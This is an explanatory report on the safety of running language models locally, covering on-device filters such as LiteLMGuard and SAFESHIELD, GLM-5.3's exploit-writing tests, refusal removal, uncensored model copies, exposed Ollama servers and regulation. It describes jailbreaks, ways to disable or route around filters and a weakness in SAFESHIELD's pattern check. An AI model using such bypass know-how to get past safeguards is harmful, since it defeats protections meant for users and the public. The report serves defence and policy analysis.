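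App developers can choose a more permissive setting for some tasks, such as summarising a text the user has supplied. Without this setting, an app could fail to summarise a news article about a murder. Developers can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a specific task. An adapter works with only one version of Apple's model, and Apple replaces the model through operating system updates. Apple's terms also prohibit certain uses, which gives the company grounds to act against an app.

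On many Android phones, apps can use Google's Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore. The service downloads the model, keeps it up to date and shares it among apps, so they do not need their own copies. Google's Android documentation describes AICore as having built-in safety features and no direct internet access. AICore keeps each request separate and does not store the prompt or the answer after processing. Both companies also restrict how much apps can use the model in the background, mainly to save battery, but this also works as a mild rate limit.

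In these designs, neither maker routinely sees what people ask the on-device model. The makers know which apps are in their stores and receive reports that developers or users choose to send, so they can correct a filter that blocks too much or too little. But they cannot recognise an influence campaign from its prompts, the way OpenAI did. An app may still record conversations and send them to its developer.

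Some features that appear to run locally also use servers. Apple sends requests that are too demanding for the device to Private Cloud Compute, which it designed so that its own staff cannot read them. Providers do not always monitor conversations processed on their servers, and the controls that apply depend on the feature.

The built-in filter covers only the built-in model. A user who finds it too strict can install another app and run an open-weight model on the same phone. Willison, for example, ran Gemma 4 E2B on an iPhone through an app. The phone's maker could remove that app from its store, but users can install almost any program on a laptop or an ordinary PC.

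### A small filter for phones

People who download a model can also run a safety filter on their device. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for phones. It checks each prompt before the language model receives it and blocks those the model shouldn't answer. Because the filter is separate from the model, it works with any language model, including one that refuses harmful prompts less reliably after quantisation.

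The researchers first considered a list of forbidden words, but it did not account for the meaning of a request and missed new wordings. They then collected a set of prompts, balanced between those a model should answer and those it should not, and trained seven small classifiers on it. The best was based on ELECTRA, an older Google model for analysing text, and classified 97.75 percent of the test prompts correctly. It misclassified 1.6 percent of one class and 2.9 percent of the other.

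They tested the filter in an Android chat app with seven language models, including Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 mini. The harmful prompts came from two public collections, one with 50 and one with 120 requests. The app sent each request plainly and in two jailbreak forms. To measure the benefit, Nakka and colleagues compared the share of unsafe replies with and without the filter:

relative safety effectiveness = 1 − (unsafe replies with filter ÷ unsafe replies without filter)

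A filter that cuts unsafe replies from 80 to 10 per 100 harmful prompts is 87.5 percent effective. In the tests, the filter's effectiveness averaged at least 87 percent. It let through no unsafe replies to DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in nested fictional scenes.

The reduction is probably real, but the baseline may be too high. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 were scored as giving unsafe replies to more than 80 percent of even the plain requests, but the scoring used a keyword search, which also counts unusually worded refusals and nonsense as unsafe. Blocking the prompt removes these false cases along with the real ones. Phi-2 also had no special training to refuse, so its rate is weak evidence about the effect of quantisation.

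The filter adds little delay. On three phones released between 2021 and early 2024, it took 100 to 160 milliseconds per prompt, or about 135 on average. In the CPU tests by Cai and colleagues, a phone with the same chip as the newest of the three took that long to process about five prompt tokens with a 7B model. The two smaller versions of ELECTRA have 14 and 110 million weights, which take up 28 and 220 MB at 16 bits per weight. A phone with room for a language model of several gigabytes can usually fit either version as well.

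LiteLMGuard checks only the prompt, so it cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent question or one that draws on a document the filter judged acceptable. It was trained on single requests, so the tests do not show how it would handle a harmful request spread over several messages.

### A filter system with four stages

Zhou and colleagues combine several existing tools around a small model. Their system, SAFESHIELD, processes each request in four stages:

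1. The input check compares the prompt with lists of known harmless and harmful patterns. Prompts that match neither go to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that detects jailbreaks.
2. The second stage sorts the request by purpose and selects instructions for handling it. A message that suggests a risk of self-harm, for example, leads the program to inform the model of that risk.
3. For factual questions, the system can search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages.
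4. The output check looks for harmful content in the answer. It also tests whether the answer stays the same when the model writes it several times, and whether the documents support it.

The input check admits a prompt as soon as it matches a harmless pattern, whatever the other two checks would have found. This order is a possible weakness because an attacker who knew the patterns could write prompts that match them, and on a local machine the patterns are in a settings file.

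Zhou and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-4B on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They compared it with the model alone and with NeMo Guardrails, a set of filter tools from Nvidia.

| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 138 of 200 | 197 of 200 |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 104 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| With SAFESHIELD | 176 of 200 | 179 of 200 |

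In a test where half the prompts were harmful, SAFESHIELD stopped 38 more harmful prompts than the model alone and blocked 18 more harmless ones. The trade-off is worse in ordinary use, where harmful prompts are rare. If one percent of 1,000 prompts were harmful, SAFESHIELD would, at the same rates, stop about two more harmful prompts and block about 89 more harmless ones. The real number of false alarms may be lower, since everyday questions about recipes and spreadsheets are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the prompts in this test.

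NeMo Guardrails blocked fewer harmful prompts than Qwen3-4B did without it. Adding safety software does not guarantee a safer system, so the system needs testing before and after the software is added, just as a model needs testing before and after quantisation.

On HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests, SAFESHIELD did better. The model alone gave harmful answers to 63 requests, while the full system gave one. Removing the input check raised the number to 27, and removing both the input and output checks raised it to 66. Removing only the output check made no difference, because the input check had already stopped nearly everything the output check would have caught.

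The system did worse on a more varied test that Zhou and colleagues put together themselves, handling 195 of 240 harmful or adversarial requests correctly (81 percent). It was weakest on answers that call for a value judgement, such as comparisons between protected groups, with 84 of 120 correct. In a separate test of disguised requests, it blocked 104 of 107 (97 percent). Anyone who chooses a filter by a single published detection rate can be badly misled, since this system's rate ranges from 81 to more than 99 percent depending on the prompts.

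### What checking the answer costs

Time is a bigger obstacle for output checks than for input checks. On HarmBench, the full system averaged 297 milliseconds per request, compared with 2,465 for the model alone, but only because it rejected most requests before the model wrote anything. With the input check off, the output check added about 1.6 seconds per request, raising the average from 2,436 milliseconds with both checks off to 4,008.

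The delay would be much longer on a slow device. Zhou and colleagues used five samples in a separate test of the consistency check. A laptop that decodes 10 tokens per second would take another 100 seconds to write five more versions of a 200-token answer one after another. Someone who wants only protection from harmful content can leave out this check, because it is meant to detect invented facts.

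A filter that must approve the complete answer also prevents the program from showing each token as it is generated. In the earlier short-chat example, the user would wait about 21 seconds for the first word instead of 1.25. The program could check the answer paragraph by paragraph, but the user might then read the beginning of a harmful answer before the filter stops the rest.

The extra memory needed depends on the guard model. Zhou and colleagues mention a four-bit version of Meta's Llama Guard with one billion weights, which take up about 0.5 GB. A PC with 16 GB of memory can hold this alongside an 8B model. On a phone with 8 GB, the guard model may leave room only for a smaller language model. If the guard model processes the prompt on the CPU, it also adds about an eighth of the 8B model's prefill time, because it has an eighth of the weights.

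A local filter does not replace monitoring across conversations. SAFESHIELD evaluates each request without using earlier ones. It does keep a log of each decision, the rule behind it and the result. A hospital or school could search that log for patterns, much as a provider does, but someone running a model alone on a laptop would be the only person reviewing their own log.

### Who can switch the filter off

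A local filter helps people who want protection. Parents may not want a homework assistant to describe methods of self-harm, and a small business may want to keep its customer chatbot from insulting anyone. Other users do not trust a model file that a stranger converted. These people have no reason to disable the filter, so even an imperfect one reduces the harmful text they see.

A person who controls the device and wants harmful output can bypass the filter. The app that Nakka and colleagues used had a switch for turning LiteLMGuard on and off, which they needed for the comparison. Removing the switch would not help much, because the person could open the same model file in another chat program without the filter.

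One of SAFESHIELD's experiments incidentally shows the effect of disabling a filter. Zhou and colleagues kept the input check running, as accurate as before, but made the program ignore its result. The share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5 to 54.0 percent.

Nakka and colleagues consider a threat that involves both kinds of user. In their scenario, an unsuspecting person downloads a quantised model that an attacker has tampered with, notices that it answers everything, and gradually starts to use it for harmful purposes. LiteLMGuard protects this person at first, but once they seek harmful answers it is supposed to stop them, and they control whether it runs.

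The user of a device is not always the person who controls it. A parent can restrict which apps a child installs on a tablet, and a clinic can lock a terminal so that it runs only one program. An employee who uses the company's server over the network has no access to the filter. In such cases, a filter on small hardware can restrict the user as much as one in a provider's data centre, as long as the user cannot install another program or obtain the weights.

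## How much risk does local running add, and what can limit it?

A good model on a gaming PC performs about as well as the best hosted models did six months to a year earlier. The open-weight models that worry security researchers most are much larger and need a server. Neither kind has a provider's controls, so the added risk depends on what the model can do and how many people can run it.

### What fits on which machine

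Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best models that could run on a top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the most capable models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks.

The gap is shorter when open-weight models of any size are included. Since January 2026, it has averaged four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

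An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, enough for the 17 GB file of Qwen 3.8 27B. A laptop with 32 GB of ordinary memory can hold the same file and give equally good answers, but much more slowly. The card's memory delivers up to 1.8 TB per second, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which limits the model to about 106 tokens per second. The limit is 5 for a CPU with dual-channel DDR5-5600 memory. A laptop with 16 GB needs a smaller model, which is further behind frontier models.

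The strongest open-weight models are far too large for either machine. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has a base of 700 billion weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The weights alone would need:

- 1,400 GB at 16 bits per weight
- 428 GB at 4.89 bits, the average for Q4_K_M in Llama 3.1 8B
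- 175 GB at two bits, without scales

Even the two-bit version would fill six RTX 5090 cards. A workstation with 512 GB of memory could load the Q4_K_M version, but few people own one.

Smaller models may catch up with today's large ones. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), a conference talk, Ahmad Osman forecast that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rates GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. If models that run on a gaming card stayed 6 to 12 months behind models like GPT-5.2, they would reach that level by December 2026, about a year earlier than Osman expects.

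People can already use a large model without a provider's controls by renting GPU servers. At $2 per GPU hour, eight 80 GB GPUs cost $16 an hour and have enough memory for GLM-5.3 in Q4_K_M. Small hardware removes no further safeguards, but it lets more people run a model without a provider because they don't need a budget for servers. Unlike a rental company's customers, they also leave no account or payment record.

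### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

The most closely studied risk of open-weight models in 2026 is their use in cyberattacks. Much of this research measures whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a program or computer.

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find such flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for further safety work. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that it published them on 25 August, three days before its own deadline.

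Anthropic published its analysis on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders five months earlier because it could build complete exploits on its own. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, give Z.ai's own figures. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers a test by the security firm Irregular.

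| Test | Tested by | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Vonk |
| Taking control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% | Vonk |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | best US score: 100% | Vonk |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | best US score: 44.4% | Vonk |
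| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Baptista and Chen |
| Attacks in several stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | best open model Irregular has tested | AsiaOne |

The two models look almost equal in Anthropic's figures, and the difference of six attempts on ExploitBench could easily be due to chance. But by September Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model, and CAISI's comparison with the best US models shows a clear gap. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task.

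In the test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 solved none, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. The evidence from this test is weak, because if four successes were split at random between two equally good models, one would get all four about one time in eight.

In a day-long session, with less than an hour of guidance from an Anthropic researcher, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

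GLM-5.3's refusals gave little protection. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. According to Vonk, two of the three techniques require access that users of a hosted Claude model do not have. The researchers also modified GLM-5.3 to remove most of its refusals, using about $4,400 worth of computing. The modified version refused between 2 and 12 percent of plainly harmful requests, down from more than 90 percent, and did no worse on science questions.

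Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. Vonk points out that the company keeps its own weights private, competes with the cheaper GLM-5.3, and ended its report by asking governments to test the model's successors. But CAISI and Irregular, which are independent of Anthropic, also rank GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model they have tested for cyberattacks.

The tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The network had no defenders watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

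Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in cyber ability vary with the test. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the closed frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most open models of 2025. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's cyber index. All these estimates leave defenders less than a year to prepare.

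There is little public evidence so far of harm from GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but six weeks is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model helped to write an exploit, especially without a provider's logs.

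### Copies without refusals

Many users who want a model without refusals can download one. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 such models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) puts the number at more than 6,500 in July 2026.

These are counts of model pages, not users. One altered model can appear many times in different quantisation formats, and some people download these models out of curiosity. But the alterations do make models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which analysed 8,608 model pages, tested 20 altered models with such requests, for example for election disinformation. Unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent of the requests on average, and the altered models complied with far more.

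*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that earlier research had shown criminals increasingly building malicious services on such models. A customer of one of these services needs only an internet connection, not the weights or a fast computer.

Legal businesses also offer altered models. In September 2026, a US start-up offered a version of GLM-5.3 for security testing with the original refusals removed, as the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 reports in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The start-up's models still do not produce text about self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. A company that hosts an altered model can therefore keep some limits, but people who download one decide for themselves which limits to apply.

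Malware could also use a local model directly. The best-known example is PromptLock, which the security firm ESET described in August 2025. It used Ollama to have an open-weight OpenAI model write parts of its code. PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, and ESET had not seen it used in an attack. The model has about 20 billion weights, or 11 GB at 4.5 bits each, so malware could hardly include it without being noticed.

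### Servers left open to the internet

Some people who run models locally put themselves at risk by accident. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can make it available over the internet by changing one setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, from January 2026, shows how often this happens.

SentinelLABS, a security research group, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable computers. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. More than a third of the servers appeared only once. About 23,000 servers, or 13 percent, appeared over 100 times and accounted for 76 percent of all observations. The 23,000 figure is a better estimate of how many servers a stranger could use regularly.

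Between 32 and 56 percent of the servers were on home or other telecoms connections, depending on how the researchers classified the networks. Nearly half used the Q4_K_M format, and models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common. Most of the servers therefore ran models small enough to fit on an ordinary PC.

Over 48 percent of the servers advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other programs. SentinelLABS rates this as the most serious risk, because a stranger could use such a server to reach its owner's files or systems. But Ollama reports tool support as a property of the model, whether or not the owner has connected any tools, so the share of servers that a stranger could use to run programs is probably much smaller.

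An exposed server without tools can still cause harm. A stranger can use it to write spam at the owner's expense and, if the model has access to private documents, ask about them. The scan counted exposed servers but did not measure how often anyone abused them. It found at least 201 servers, about 0.1 percent of the total, with standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher, since not every server reveals its instructions.

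Software flaws make an exposed server more dangerous. A recent example is CVE-2026-7482, a memory leak in Ollama. This kind of leak can give an outsider pieces of the program's memory, which may include prompts and answers that some users chose a local model to keep private.

This is the easiest of the risks to reduce. An owner can keep Ollama's default setting, install updates, and require a password if other people need access. SentinelLABS recommends the same authentication, monitoring and network controls as for any other server on the internet. It mainly objects to relying on owners because nobody can make them act. A cloud company can shut down a customer's exposed server, but often no one has that power over a computer in a private home. The researchers could not assign 16 to 19 percent of the servers to any type of network.

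### The dispute over added risk

AISI worries mainly that a release can't be undone. The developer has to judge the risk before release, because later discoveries about how to misuse the model apply to every existing copy. Nobody monitors those copies, so attacks may go unnoticed until they cause damage.

AISI also lists the benefits:

- Prompts and answers stay with the user, which matters for patient records or unpublished source code.
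- The user can adapt the model to a particular task and pays only for computing.
- The model does not change or disappear when a provider changes its plans.
- Some safety research needs access to the weights, including work by AISI's own staff.

A local model also works without an internet connection, for example in a remote clinic.

Defenders have another argument for open weights. To show that a flaw is serious, a security tester may need to write an exploit for it, and a filter can't distinguish the tester's request for help from a criminal's. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people who protect systems. Anthropic's answer is to vet defenders and give them special access, but a small company or a volunteer who maintains free software may not get it.

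The added risk depends on how much more harm people can do with a local model than with the tools they already have, including search engines, hacking software and hosted models. Both sides have good arguments about what open weights make possible, but neither side's arguments measure this difference.

Running a model locally probably adds little to people's ability to produce scams and propaganda. Hosted models already write convincing messages, and criminals have used them for that. A local model mainly lowers the chance of getting caught, because no provider sees the prompts. A 27B model on a laptop is good enough for such texts, so this risk extends to small hardware.

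For cyberattacks, the added risk depends more on the attacker's skill. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without advanced models. A skilled attacker may therefore gain speed and volume more than new abilities. The costs in AISI's tests suggest this gain could be large. A run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

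A beginner might gain more, but the tests in the table do not show how much. They measure what the model can do alone or with an expert's guidance. To measure the added risk, researchers would have to compare how beginners do on the same task with and without the model.

The first open model with a dangerous ability adds more risk than the tenth, because attackers already have nine others when the tenth comes out. Developers can use this argument to justify each new release, even though the releases together have greatly expanded what anyone can download.

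### Measures before release

**Filtering the training data** keeps dangerous knowledge out of the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological weapons before training 6.9B models. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such texts, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

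The main objection to filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous facts in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find them by itself. Filtering is also less promising against cyberattacks, because the skills needed to find a flaw overlap so heavily with ordinary programming that a developer could hardly remove them without making the model worse at programming.

**Safeguards that resist retraining** are meant to make it hard to undo a model's refusals or give it a dangerous ability it lacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attempts to remove the protection, which then withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to the attack could defeat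 such protections. Attackers can keep trying for years, so they may find an attack the developer didn't think to test.

**Testing before release** shows developers and governments what a model can do while they can still act. AISI and CAISI tested the cyber abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 while it was only available as a hosted service. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, giving defenders a short warning.

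The objection is that a test does not oblige anyone to act on the results. Z.ai did its own safety work before it published GLM-5.3, but Anthropic was still able to remove the model's refusals. A useful test of an open-weight model therefore measures what it can do without its refusals. If that is too dangerous, withholding the weights is the only reliable safeguard.

**A head start for defenders** can limit risk even if the ability later becomes widely available. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's weights appeared a little over four months later. The method works only if someone fixes the flaws within that time, and finding a flaw is often quicker than installing the fix on every affected device.

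### Measures after release

Hosting platforms can make altered models harder to find. Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker. But other models with similar descriptions, some from the same uploader, stayed online, and the company did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

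The policy is hard to apply because it depends on a model's purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that doing so only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, countered that free distribution attracts criminals, although determined ones could alter a model themselves. Taking a model down therefore mainly stops casual users, and only until someone uploads the file elsewhere. Hugging Face could at least apply its existing rule consistently to models openly advertised for attacks.

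Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. An order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. US controls on weights also do not bind Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot.

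Controls on chips can affect those companies, because they need large numbers of processors to train and host their models. The controls could slow the development of the next GLM, but they would do little about models people can already download, because a 17 GB file runs on hardware that any electronics shop sells.

Faster updates protect people whichever model an attacker uses. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the danger came from the delay between publishing a fix and installing it on users' computers. Software makers can shorten that delay or publish the details later. But some organisations cannot update quickly, such as hospitals that must first test every change to their equipment. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which encourages organisations to improve basic security and use AI for defence.

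### The law in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. It exempts open-weight developers from some of the documentation rules, unless their model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

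The Act presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per weight and token. By that estimate, a 27B model would reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens of training:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 27 billion) ≈ 62 trillion

For an 8B model the figure is about 208 trillion. Many models that fit on a laptop will therefore stay below the threshold, although the Commission can designate a model for other reasons.

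The rules rarely apply to people who modify a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Anthropic needed about 2,200 GPU hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if each GPU ran continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second, that would be about 8 × 10²¹ operations. A third of the original training computation for a model just at the systemic-risk threshold is more than 400 times as much.

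No US federal law requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒. In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before release, but it does not cover open models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require them to keep their weights private or make refusals hard to remove.

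In both places, using a model to break into someone's computer or defraud them is a crime, wherever the model runs. These laws target the person who does the harm, so they still apply when no provider is involved. But the police first have to find that person, often in another country and without a provider's logs.
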